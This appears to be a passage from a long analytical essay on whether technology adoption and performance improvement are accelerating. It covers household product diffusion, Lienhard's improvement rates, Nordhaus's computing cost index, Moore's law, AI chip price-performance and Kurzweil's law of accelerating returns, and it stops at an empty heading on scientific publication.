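*New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, which covers 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996, found that diffusion sped up. A product that reached 5% of homes in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. The speed of diffusion therefore doubled in 34 years, or grew about 2% a year.

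The study estimated that k rose by a constant amount, about 0.09 every ten years, which is linear rather than exponential growth. If this linear rise continued, a product reaching 5% of homes in 2020 would need about 4.4 years, while continued growth of 2% a year would shorten the time to about three. Between 1946 and 1980, the linear and exponential curves are hard to tell apart.

The trend toward faster adoption disappeared once the analysis accounted for income, unemployment, demographic change and the types of product on sale. American households were buying new products faster largely because they had more money and because the products were different. These factors explained the trend without a general acceleration in technology or a growing taste for novelty. A forecaster who extended the trend would in effect be forecasting incomes and the kinds of goods that companies will invent.

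The size of the trend is also somewhat uncertain. The study measured diffusion against each product's estimated ceiling, and its data ended in 1996, before half of American homes had a personal computer. If the estimated ceiling is too low, a product seems to have finished spreading sooner than it did. Because this error mostly affects recent products, it could exaggerate the acceleration.

### The dispute over faster adoption

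The belief that adoption keeps speeding up owes much to one chart. W. Michael Cox and Richard Alm, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, published it in the *New York Times* in 2008. It shows adoption curves for American household products, which are steeper for recent products. The *Harvard Business Review* later used a version in an article on the quickening pace of adoption. According to that article, the telephone took decades to reach half of American homes, while the cellphone took five years or less.

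*The Illusion of Acceleration*, an essay on the chart, accepts most of the data but rejects the comparison between the spread of telephones and cellphones. The early telephone was of little use until other people had one, and companies had to string wires to every home. The first cellphone owners could call anyone with a landline, and people already knew what a telephone was for. Graedel likewise calls accelerating change "more myth than reality" and argues that cellphones and the internet spread on infrastructure that already existed.

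Comparisons that give the opposite result are easy to find. According to *The Illusion of Acceleration*, radio took 12 years to go from 10% to 75% of American homes, television took nine, and the personal computer took 24. People could use a radio the day they bought it, but many who bought a computer in 1981 had to work out what to do with it.

The essay attributes the steeper curves on the chart to waves of technology. Early electrical products spread slowly because few homes had electricity and suppliers had not settled on a type of current. Later ones spread faster because they could be plugged in. When information technology arrived, adoption slowed again, then sped up as people grew used to computers and networks. On this account, a chart that ends late in a wave will always seem to show acceleration. The account fits the personal computer well, but with only two waves, it is hard to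 distinguish this pattern from a gradual trend toward faster adoption with a few slow exceptions.

*New Product Diffusion Acceleration* found that products that needed large investments in infrastructure, such as radio, television and cellphones, spread faster than others. This is weaker evidence against the critics than it first seems, because the study compared products only after they had reached 5% of homes. Broadcasters had to build stations before many people would buy a set, so much of the delay came before the measurement began. A chart that starts at 10% would leave out the same delay.

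Comparing one technology across countries avoids the problem of comparing different products, such as telephones and cellphones. Americans began buying cars rapidly around 1910, the British around 1930 and the Japanese in the 1950s, and Grübler found that diffusion was faster in countries that started later. Late starters could learn from earlier adopters and buy a better product, but their adoption also leveled off at a lower level. By the 1990s the United States had almost 600 cars per thousand people, Britain about 400 and Japan about 300. Railways reached Albania almost a century after England, whose network became about a third denser than Germany's and almost twice as dense as France's. This is mixed evidence of acceleration, because the late starters adopted less and the inventions they adopted were already old.

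The better reply to the critics uses adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. These lags have tended to be shorter for newer inventions, and poor countries in particular now wait much less than they did in the nineteenth century. Lighter technologies probably explain part of this, since importing a few computers is easier than building a railway. Still, the pattern covers many countries and does not depend on a few American products.

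Arrival is a very loose measure of adoption, however. It counts a country with one telephone exchange as an adopter, just like a country with a telephone in every home. Since about 1900, countries have differed much more in how intensively people use a technology than in whether they have it at all. The gap in intensity between rich and poor countries has widened even as arrival lags have converged. The critics and their opponents can therefore both be right, because new technologies can reach more places sooner without reaching most people there any sooner.

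### Generative AI

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, has become the standard example of fast adoption. *The Illusion of Acceleration* attributes its speed to five features that the sociologist Everett Rogers used to explain why some innovations spread faster than others. ChatGPT seemed better than other ways of producing text, it worked by typing into a box, which people were used to, it was simple, people could try it free and without risk, and they constantly read about others using it. It also ran on computers, phones and internet connections that hundreds of millions of people already had, so comparing it with the telephone has the same flaw as comparing the cellphone with the telephone.

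Lynn's measure would not give AI a clear place in the record either, because the result depends on which discovery is chosen as the starting point. Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, in 2017, five years before the launch. Starting from the perceptron, an early neural network from 1958, would make the wait 64 years.

After the launch, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as adoption. The essay calls ChatGPT an overnight success only in the sense that many people tried it. Suppose that 60% of workers have tried a chatbot, a third of those use one every week, and the weekly users rely on it for a tenth of their working hours. Adoption is then 60% if measured by people who have tried it, 20% by weekly users, and 2% by hours of work. The share who have tried it could rise by at most another two-thirds, while the share of hours could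 rise fiftyfold. The technology would therefore be well past the middle of its S-curve by the first measure but near the start by the last.

A high trial rate does not guarantee heavy use later. About a third of American households owned an electric knife within seven years of its invention, while blenders took three times as long to reach that level. Many owners then stopped using the knives, and far more homes now have a blender. An employer can also make all its staff adopters at once by requiring a tool, even if they find little use for it. To measure how far generative AI has spread at work, researchers have to ask people how often they use it, for which tasks and for how many hours, and repeat the questions in later years.

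## How fast machines improved, from steam engines to rockets

A machine's performance is easier to define than its spread, because a clock's accuracy doesn't depend on how many households own one. Lienhard, then a mechanical engineering professor at the University of Kentucky, used performance records to test whether the pace of improvement had changed over the centuries. He found that technologies roughly doubled in quality during an engineer's working life until the 1830s, when newer ones began to improve faster.

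His rule starts from an assumption about expectations. Engineers and the public get used to a certain percentage improvement in a device, and within one generation they neither demand nor absorb more than that. He took a generation to be an engineer's most inventive years, from the mid or late twenties to the mid or late fifties, which is about thirty years. If quality multiplies by n in that time, then

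Q = Q₀ × n^((t − t₀)/30)

where Q₀ is the quality at a starting date t₀. This is ordinary exponential growth at a yearly rate of n^(1/30) − 1. The choice of thirty years has no effect on the curve, since a 2.5-fold gain in thirty years is the same growth as a 1.36-fold gain in ten. The table lists all fourteen series by starting date.

| Technology and measure | Years | n | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
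|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.96 | 2.3% | 31 years |
| Steam plants, efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| Human flight, height | 1792–1961 | 2.64 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 | 2.1% | 34 years |
| Drilled wells, depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Refrigeration, coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5 | 10.8% | 7 years |
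| Diving vehicles, depth | 1865–1960 | 3.46 | 4.2% | 17 years |
| Incandescent lamps, light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 | 6.4% | 11 years |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 9 years |
| Radio, broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Liquid-fueled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 807 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000 | 47% | 1.8 years |
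| Computers, speed | 1945–1970 | 1 trillion | 151% | 9 months |
| Integrated circuits, components | 1959–1976 | 2 billion | 104% | 12 months |

The largest values of n are projections. The record for integrated circuits covers only 17 years, during which the fitted curve rises about 190,000-fold rather than two-billion-fold.

Lienhard included only measures limited by human ingenuity alone. For example, he counted the depth reached by diving vehicles but not by divers with breathing gear, whose bodies set the limit. He measured refrigeration by the inverse of absolute temperature, minus its value at room temperature. On that scale, the best refrigeration improved about 3,700-fold between 1860 and 1933. Measured in degrees below room temperature, it improved 4.6-fold and had almost no room left to improve, because it was close to absolute zero. Lienhard preferred the inverse because it is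 more fundamental in thermodynamics and has no ceiling, but the 10.8% annual improvement depends on that choice.

### Whether each technology keeps its rate

Lienhard's clock data suggest that a technology's rate of improvement can change once established, though he considered it "unwaveringly true" that it does not. A clock of about 1580 ran for about 0.03 days before it was a second off, one of 1758 ran for 9.8 days, and one at the US Naval Observatory in 1904 ran for 66.7. Accuracy grew by about 3.2% a year up to 1758 and by about 1.3% a year afterwards. The clock he lists for Greenwich Observatory in 1850 was less accurate than the one from 1758. He noticed that the eighteenth-century clocks were above his trend line, but he treated them as a temporary deviation.

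Human flight is a more extreme case. In 1783, balloonists in Paris went from 84 feet to 9,000 feet in under seven weeks. Fliers could go little higher until they got breathing equipment in the 1920s. Lienhard classed the gap as a physical limit and described growth as resuming in 1923, yet he cited balloon ascents as evidence that a technology keeps its rate of improvement even after going undeveloped for a long time. A forecast made in 1790 from that rate would have been wrong for more than a century.

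Progress in integrated circuits also slowed after his study. In his data, the number of components doubled about every 12 months. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, report a growth rate for processors that doubles the number of transistors about every 23 months, based on data up to 2006. That is still very fast exponential growth, but about half the earlier rate.

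### Replacement and physical limits

Lienhard ended a series at what he called replacement, when a new development "redefines the character of the device", or completion, when further inventions could no longer keep improving it. Electric and atomic clocks replaced mechanical ones after the 1920s. Steam plants reached completion by about 1850, because thermodynamics and the available materials had begun to limit their efficiency.

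These definitions make exponential growth easier to find. An analyst can call a leap above the line a replacement and a sag below it completion, and the remaining points will look fairly straight. Lienhard also drew the boundaries between series inconsistently. He ended the series for mechanical clocks when electric timekeeping arrived, but he put an electric locomotive that reached 131 miles an hour in 1903 in the same series as early steam cars and modern racing cars. If he had started a new series with each new kind of engine, land transport would not have a 160-year record of steady growth.

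The case for treating steam as complete is better, because efficiency has a known ceiling. Lienhard's curve for steam efficiency, if extended, passes 100% in 1911, while a Parsons turbine of 1912 achieved 24.8%. But improvement had only slowed, and efficiency in his table still rose from 14.2% in 1843 to 26.8% in 1902, or about 1.1% a year. *Exponential Technology Improvements*, an informal web page that uses data from the Calgary engineer Grant Walker, finds that the efficiency of coal engines doubled about every 60 years for almost three centuries, or 1.2% a year, compared with Lienhard's 3.1% for the years before 1850. Both curves are exponential, and the difference shows how much a growth rate can depend on where the record stops.

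The limit on air speed was less absolute, because faster passenger flight was physically possible but not worth the cost. If air speed had kept growing tenfold every thirty years, the 1965 record of 2,070 miles an hour would have reached about 211,000 by 2025, more than eight times the speed needed to escape the earth's gravity. Lienhard expected the growth to end because starting, stopping and turning had come to determine how long a journey took. Ayres (1987) adds in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* that turbulence increases sharply near the speed of sound and an aircraft needs disproportionately more power, so Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometer as slower airliners.

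Ayres, whose envelope curves Schön had discussed twenty years earlier, argued that technology advances through barriers and breakthroughs, with research most productive just after a breakthrough and less productive as the next barrier approaches. His best numerical example is the cracking of petroleum, which turns heavy oil into gasoline. The first process, from 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. Its successors in 1922, 1936 and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved performance by 22%, 35% and 25%. Performance doubled in 29 years, at about 2.5% a year, while the cost of developing a new process rose about 160-fold. Performance did not improve further after 1942. This would have been hard to predict from the performance figures alone, because the last improvement was larger than the first.

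Equal gains in engineering units can also differ greatly in usefulness, which a smooth curve would not show. Ayres notes that raising a furnace's temperature from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was of little use in the nineteenth century, but raising it from 1,500°C to 1,550°C made large-scale steelmaking possible, because refining steel requires about 1,540°C.

### The break in the 1830s

To compare technologies, Lienhard calculated how long each took to improve 2.7-fold. The time was about 40 years for those that began before the 1830s. For later ones, it halved with every 25 years that passed before the technology began. He fitted the curve

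T = 40 × e^(−(s − 1832)/35.8)

where s is the year in which the technology began and T is the time it takes to improve 2.7-fold. The correlation was 0.92. He thought that technology had begun to feed on itself, because people who saw faster improvement came to demand it in new devices. He linked the change to the rise of industrial research laboratories and professional engineers.

The evidence for a constant rate before the 1830s is thin. Only four of the fourteen series begin before then, and their improvement times range from 31 to 49 years. The record for land transport runs to 1965, and most of the sustained growth in the height of human flight came after 1923, so only the other two series, clocks and steam engines, provide much evidence about the earlier period. The exact end date of 1832 is also doubtful, because it is only the year when the curve for later technologies reaches 40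 years. Wells improved no faster than steam engines had, even though their record begins in 1841.

The later acceleration is clearer in the data, but it may partly reflect how the technologies were chosen. Slow technologies that began centuries ago have had time to accumulate impressive gains. One that began in 1945 and improved by 2% a year would have gained only about 80% by 1975, and few people would have bothered to chart it. Four of the five fastest series came from charts that other writers had already published about modern technology.

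Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found that across 28 technologies, those with newer patents tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.54. They suggest that technology as a whole may be speeding up, but that selection probably also contributes to the pattern. If many technologies are in development at any time, people will mostly continue with those that improve faster than existing ones, and only those will spread widely enough for researchers to study.

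The curve also gives predictions that proved far too high. Petroleum cracking, which began in 1913, should have improved by about 27% a year, but it improved by only 2.5%. Solar cells, first used in 1958, should have improved by about 130% a year, but in Triulzi and Magee's data for 1968 to 2009, the watts they supplied per dollar rose by only about 10% a year. In 1979, Lienhard calculated that a newly invented device would improve five-million-fold in a decade if the trend continued. For a device invented in 2025, the same curve gives a doubling time of about seven weeks. New technologies may well improve faster than old ones on average, but by far less than the curve implies.

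### Rates across thirty technologies

Triulzi and Magee later published a much broader sample of 398 measurements for 30 technologies. For each technology, they also gave the slope of the line fitted to the natural logarithm of its performance over time. These slopes run from 0.012 to 0.651. A slope of 0.651 compounds to growth of 92% a year, though people often read it as 65%. The table shows the compounded rates for nine of the technologies.

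| Technology and measure | Years of data | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, yield per acre | 1996–2015 | 1.2% | 58 years |
| Electric motors, power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Combustion engines, power per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 5.9% | 12 years |
| Batteries, energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7.3% | 10 years |
| Solar cells, watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 10% | 7 years |
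| Passenger aircraft, passenger-miles per hour | 1926–1975 | 13% | 6 years |
| Genome sequencing, base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 34% | 2.4 years |
| Wireless communication, data rate | 1970–2009 | 66% | 1.4 years |
| Optical communication, data rate × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 92% | 1.1 years |

Aircraft improved faster here than in the 1979 study because passenger-miles per hour depend on the number of seats as well as speed. Lienhard deliberately ignored size, so he would not have counted some of this growth.

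In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) analyzed 28 technologies and found that an exponential curve fitted each one's performance over time well. Fewer than half fitted as well when performance was plotted against the number of patents. Some technologies kept improving exponentially even though their patent counts did not grow exponentially, so steady improvement does not require exponential growth in every measure of effort. Petroleum cracking shows, however, that steady improvement can become very expensive.

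These fits probably make growth look steadier than it was. Triulzi and Magee estimated each rate only from results that broke the previous record. A technology that has stopped improving sets no more records, so its final plateau doesn't lower the estimated rate. Several series are also very short, such as those for 3D printing, with five points, and magnetic resonance imaging, with six. A slow change in the growth rate would be hard to see in so few points.

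Most technologies have no long performance record, so researchers have tried to estimate their rates of improvement from patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* covers 1,757 fields and gives rates from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. The average is about 19%, but more than 60% of the fields are below 12.5%, so a small number of fast ones raise the average considerably. These estimates depend mainly on how central a field's patents are in the network of patent citations. Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) extended the approach to branches of AI in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, arguing that no precise method existed for comparing their performance.

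The patent method gives only rough estimates for individual technologies. In Triulzi and Magee's data, it puts the improvement rate of electronic computing at three times the measured rate, and that of optical communication at little more than half. Relying on any single figure would be unwise, particularly one as extreme as 228.8%.

### Steps instead of smooth curves

A straight line on a logarithmic plot can also hide long periods without progress. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis reported in 2005 that performance moved in irregular steps more often than along a smooth S-curve. Sood, James and colleagues built a forecasting model on this idea in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012) and tested it on 25 technologies in six markets. The model estimates how large a technology's next improvement will be and when it will come. Average growth is the size of the step, on a logarithmic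 scale, divided by the wait. Incandescent lamps improved by about 12% at a time, with nearly 20 years between improvements, while LEDs improved by about 40% every three and a half years.

Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of each record and tried to predict them. In the simplest versions of the models, an exponential had nearly twice the median error of a forecast of no change. The model of steps and waits did slightly better than that forecast. Many technologies did not improve much in five years, even if they had improved quickly over several decades. Schön had worried about projecting long-run averages for this reason.

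The study also found that newer technologies improved faster, with a correlation above 0.6 between starting date and growth rate. This supports Lienhard, but the pattern is much less consistent within individual markets. Magnetic storage, introduced in 1937, improved faster than four newer kinds of computer memory. Flow batteries, which date from 1980, improved more slowly than either of the older battery types. Among computer displays, the oldest and newest technologies both improved by about 10% a year. Much of the overall acceleration could come from comparing old lamps and batteries with newer equipment for storing and sending data.

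### Why there is no common rate

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) offers a possible explanation for why technologies might all improve exponentially but at different rates. In the model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, and science supplies fresh ideas to combine. The stock of ideas grows exponentially, and engineers in every field draw on it, but some designs make it much easier than others to turn an idea into better performance.

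Interactions between parts are one obstacle to improvement. If changing one component disturbs many others, engineers have to solve several problems before they can use a new idea. Machines that carry power are especially prone to this, because their parts have to match one another and often do several jobs at once. Chips that process information are easier to divide into separate modules. Physical scaling also matters, because the same proportional change in a dimension can improve one technology far more than another. Doubling the size of a blast furnace, for example, cuts its cost by about 40%.

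The measured rates fit this account fairly well. Triulzi and Magee list eight technologies for storing energy or converting it to power, and none improved by more than 16% a year. The three they list for storing information improved by 31% to 54% a year. The account may also explain part of the acceleration that Lienhard found, because his later series include radio, computers and integrated circuits, but it explains less about his rockets and particle accelerators. Basnet and Magee developed the model to explain differences in rates that researchers had already observed, and they call for independent tests of its other predictions.

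There is therefore considerable support for the idea that many technologies improve exponentially for a time, but not for the idea that they share a common rate. At the median rate among the thirty technologies, performance would improve 19-fold over twenty years. At the rate for hybrid corn it would improve by 27%, and at the rate for optical communication about 450,000-fold.

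## The cost and speed of computing since the nineteenth century

Lienhard's record of computer speed covered only 25 years, from 1945 to 1970. The Yale economist William Nordhaus extended it back to hand arithmetic in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares 253 devices, including abacuses, adding machines, mainframes and personal computers. Despite the title, his growth figures start in 1850. They show slow improvement until the Second World War, then growth of about 57% a year for six decades.

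### One scale for clerks and computers

Nordhaus defined one unit of computer power as the speed of hand calculation, which is about that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Early machines were only modestly better. Burroughs, an American manufacturer, reported in 1909 that its adding machine cut the time a clerk needed to add a column of figures from nine minutes to a minute and a half. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120.

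Addition speed alone is a poor measure of a modern computer. For machines built between World War II and about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula that also included memory, word length and the time needed for input and output. For later machines he used standard test programs that do tasks such as compressing files and playing chess. He then linked these measures into a single index. Errors could have built up across the links, so he checked the index by having a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this direct test, compared with 410 billion times according to the index.

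The cost of a calculation was mostly the cost of owning the machine. Nordhaus assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, 10% depreciation and 10% interest, and added operating costs. His index probably understates progress, because many of today's computing tasks were impossible at any price a century ago. Growth rates over short periods also depend on which programs are used to test the computers. Two sets of test programs, run on the same 30 computers from 1998 and 1999, gave improvements of 27% and 46% a year.

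### The break around 1944

Nordhaus reported logarithmic growth rates, which are lower than compounded ones when growth is fast. The table gives the compounded rates for computer power per dollar, after inflation.

| Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
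| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The first figure is so uncertain that it is consistent with no improvement. When Nordhaus compared typical machines from different periods instead, he found early gains of around 3% a year, similar to those of the economy as a whole. Placing the break in 1944 fitted the data best, though the years around it fitted almost as well. Engineers were then moving from mechanical calculators to electronic machines with stored programs.

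A single exponential curve does not fit this record. A curve drawn from hand calculation in 1850 to the computers of 2006 rises by about 20% a year, which would have made the machines of 1944 about 30 million times as fast as a clerk. The best machines before the Second World War were between 10 and 100 times as fast. Extrapolating forwards from 1940 at 3% a year would have predicted a sevenfold improvement by 2006, but the median machine of 2000–2006 was about 47 billion times as powerful as the median machine of 1900–1939.

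The early data are poor. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the figures for only 12 reasonably reliable, and estimates for early machines differed by as much as a factor of three. Errors of that size are far too small to explain a gap of at least 300,000-fold. Growth after the war was only loosely exponential, since the rate in the fastest decade was more than four times that in the slowest.

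### Moore's law

The best-known forecast of growth in computing concerns the number of components on a chip. Putting more components on a chip spreads its manufacturing cost over more of them but makes defects more likely, so at any time some number of components per chip makes each one cheapest. Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, put this number at 50 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He wrote that it had been doubling roughly every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. His forecast was close. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in those ten years, one fewer than he expected.

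Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, then explained where the growth had come from. By this time he was counting components on the most complex chips, not on those with the lowest cost per component. The number of components had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become 20 times as large, and finer lines let engineers fit 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, such as wasting less space between components.

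Moore thought cleverness could contribute only another factor of four, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. This is consistent with his figures, which show that larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a doubling about every 1.7 years. Nordhaus attributes a doubling time of 18 months to him, but the 1975 paper gives two years. Transistor counts in Intel's processors later grew at about the rate Moore forecast. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* reports 2,300 transistors in Intel's first processor in 1971 and 42 million in its Pentium 4 in 2000, which is a doubling about every two years.

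The forecast was also partly an industry target. Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". A company that expected its competitors to double chip density in two years had to aim for the same, and its suppliers had to have the equipment ready. Moore had assumed such effort from the start. He wrote in 1965 that higher manufacturing yields needed only engineering work, and in 1975 that companies could keep reducing defects as long as it was profitable. They did so with a research workforce that grew more than 18-fold. Schön had warned that forecasts can change what they predict, and Moore's probably helped bring about the growth it predicted. The steadiness of the curve is therefore weak evidence for a law that would also apply to industries without such a target.

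### How density, speed, energy use and price diverged

For decades, smaller transistors also made computers faster without making them hotter, because a chip's power consumption depended on its area and not on how many transistors it held. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2004. Manufacturers could still add transistors, but heat kept them from raising clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Instead, they put several processors, or cores, on a chip. Extra cores help a computer do many tasks at once but may do little to speed up a single task.

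In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They studied central processing units (CPUs), which run most ordinary software, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel and have become the main chips for AI. The research organization Epoch AI has more recent figures for AI chips. All rates in the table are compounded and adjusted for inflation.

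| Performance per dollar | Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 2000–2005 | 57% | 1.5 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| CPUs | 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| CPUs | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| GPUs | 2006–2015 | 39% | 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| GPUs | 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

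Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown in computing to the mid-2010s, but their CPU figures also show a large slowdown after 2005. The CPU rates are averages of four tests, and the tests' results differ after 2015. Performance per dollar grew by 10% and 12% a year on the two tests that measure how many tasks a computer can complete in a given time, but fell by 13% a year on one that measures how quickly it finishes a single task. Demand from AI and the chip shortages after 2020 may have raised prices.

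The 49% for AI chips is an average weighted by sales. It is close to the average rate that Nordhaus found after 1945, and Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI*, still gave the same figure in November 2026. But it rests on only twelve quarters, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then jumped to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. A comparison over a longer period supports the 49% figure. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar, or roughly 49% a year over nine years.

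Much of the gain comes from using less precise numbers, which are often precise enough for AI. Epoch AI's index corrects for precision by multiplying a chip's peak number of operations per second by the number of bits in each. Real programs rarely reach that peak. Epoch AI finds that the speed of AI chips at a fixed precision of 16 bits grew by 36% a year. Their energy efficiency grew by 40% a year, according to its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Other parts of the computer lagged. The Computer History Museum's *2015*, a page on fifty years of Moore's law, notes that the speed of hard disks grew much more slowly than their storage density because they have moving parts.

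### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats Moore's law as one episode in a longer acceleration. Kurzweil argued that each computing technology follows an S-curve, and that another takes over as the first nears its limits. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. Envelope curves rely on the same kind of succession, but Kurzweil added that the envelope itself gets steeper. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 famous machines and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

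His explanation is feedback. Let V be computer power per dollar, W the stock of knowledge about building computers, and N the amount spent on computing. Power is proportional to knowledge, and people gain knowledge in proportion to the total computing they can buy, which is N × V. If spending is constant, W grows at a constant percentage. If spending grows exponentially at rate n, then

dW/dt = k e^(nt) W, so W = W₀ exp[(k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

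where k is the initial growth rate of knowledge. This is a double exponential. Kurzweil's own solution is slightly wrong, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but his assumptions do lead to the curve he wanted. They also make the acceleration depend on spending. If spending leveled off, the same equations would give ordinary exponential growth.

Kurzweil applied the idea beyond computing. He claimed that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the rate in the year 2000. A rate that doubles smoothly every ten years gives about 15,000 years. The larger number comes from applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade.

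If the rate of progress means the absolute yearly gain, it can double every decade without superexponential growth, because constant growth of 7.2% a year would produce that doubling. Kurzweil went further and said that the acceleration was itself growing exponentially, but he gave no unit for measuring progress across all technologies. He referred instead to paradigm shifts, and their frequency depends on which events the person counting them includes.

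### Testing for acceleration

Nordhaus and Kurzweil both found that progress in computing had sped up, but they disagreed about when. At Kurzweil's early rate, performance per dollar would have risen about 10,000-fold between 1910 and 1950. Nordhaus's rates imply a rise of roughly 12-fold, most of it after 1945. Kurzweil's choice of famous machines and the poor early data may explain part of the difference.

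Tests by Nagy and colleagues support Kurzweil and Nordhaus in rejecting a single exponential, but they cannot settle whether growth sped up gradually or in one jump. The six records tested cover technologies from punch cards to optical disks, from single cables to optical fiber, and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. After a penalty for extra parameters, two exponentials joined at a break scored best on five records. A hyperbola scored best on the sixth, and better than Kurzweil's double exponential on four of the six. The differences were too small to rank the curves reliably. Unlike Nordhaus, Nagy and colleagues declined to treat the breaks they found as technological revolutions.

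The curves give very different forecasts, and Nagy and colleagues could not estimate with useful precision when the hyperbolas would reach infinity. Their data came from a 2006 collection and so include little of the later slowdown in CPUs. Like Triulzi and Magee, they used only record-breaking results, which can hide stagnation.

Later data on AI chips show price-performance still growing exponentially, but not at the accelerating rate Kurzweil expected. The double exponential he fitted to twentieth-century machines implies a doubling every 11 months by 2023, compared with every 1.7 years for AI chips. He forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. Epoch AI's figures for early that year imply that $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 35,000 billion 16-bit operations per second, several hundred times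 less than he forecast.

### From computing to technology as a whole

Computing is an unusual technology to generalize from. Nordhaus called its productivity gains far larger than those of any other good or service on record. On his logarithmic scale, electricity became about 6% cheaper relative to wages each year in the half-century after its introduction, while computer power became 47% cheaper each year in the six decades after the Second World War. Kurzweil replied that his law covers all technology but is easiest to measure where information is involved. His best example is the Human Genome Project. Critics had said it would take thousands of years at the speeds then possible, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Extrapolation succeeded there, but genome sequencing is also among the fastest-improving technologies in Triulzi and Magee's sample.

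Batteries have improved exponentially, at 7.3% a year in Triulzi and Magee's data, though much more slowly than chips. Some writers have nonetheless treated only digital technology as exponential. *The Second Machine Age*, a book quoted in MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, describes technical progress in general as improving exponentially but makes an exception for batteries because they are chemical devices. Kurzweil argued more persuasively that growth outside computing should also be exponential, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. This could explain why many technologies improve by a percentage each year, but not why that percentage should rise, or be as high in farming as in electronics.

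Computing technologies have also succeeded one another less regularly than Kurzweil's account implies. Nordhaus pointed out that the enormous gains in the three decades before 2006 came from improving one basic design, the stored-program computer built around a microprocessor. The growth rate roughly quadrupled from 1975–1985 to 1985–1995 without a new paradigm in Kurzweil's sense. When improvements in CPU speed slowed, GPUs took over some of the work, much as he would have predicted. But GPUs are also integrated circuits, and they help only with problems that can be split into many parallel calculations, so programs that must run their steps in order gained much less.

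The usual objection to exponential forecasts is that growth runs out of resources, as when rabbits reach a new habitat, multiply and eat all the food. Kurzweil answered that technological evolution draws on the growing order of the technology itself, since engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and on human ingenuity and changing markets, which keep supplying new options. He thought the physical limits of matter and energy would not constrain growth during this century. Better design tools do create feedback, but chipmakers still needed many more researchers to maintain the same rate of improvement. Kurzweil's equations also require spending on computing to keep growing, and he did not explain in his reply why it could grow without limit.

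*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) criticizes the bolder claim that the law proves a "Singularity" is inevitable. Kurzweil dates this event to 2045, when he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He accepted that growth would remain finite and would only look like a rupture to people living through it, and that a computer with the capacity of a brain would not automatically think like one. He expected engineers to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its design, but this is a separate forecast, and the price of computing alone cannot support it.

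## The growth of scientific publication

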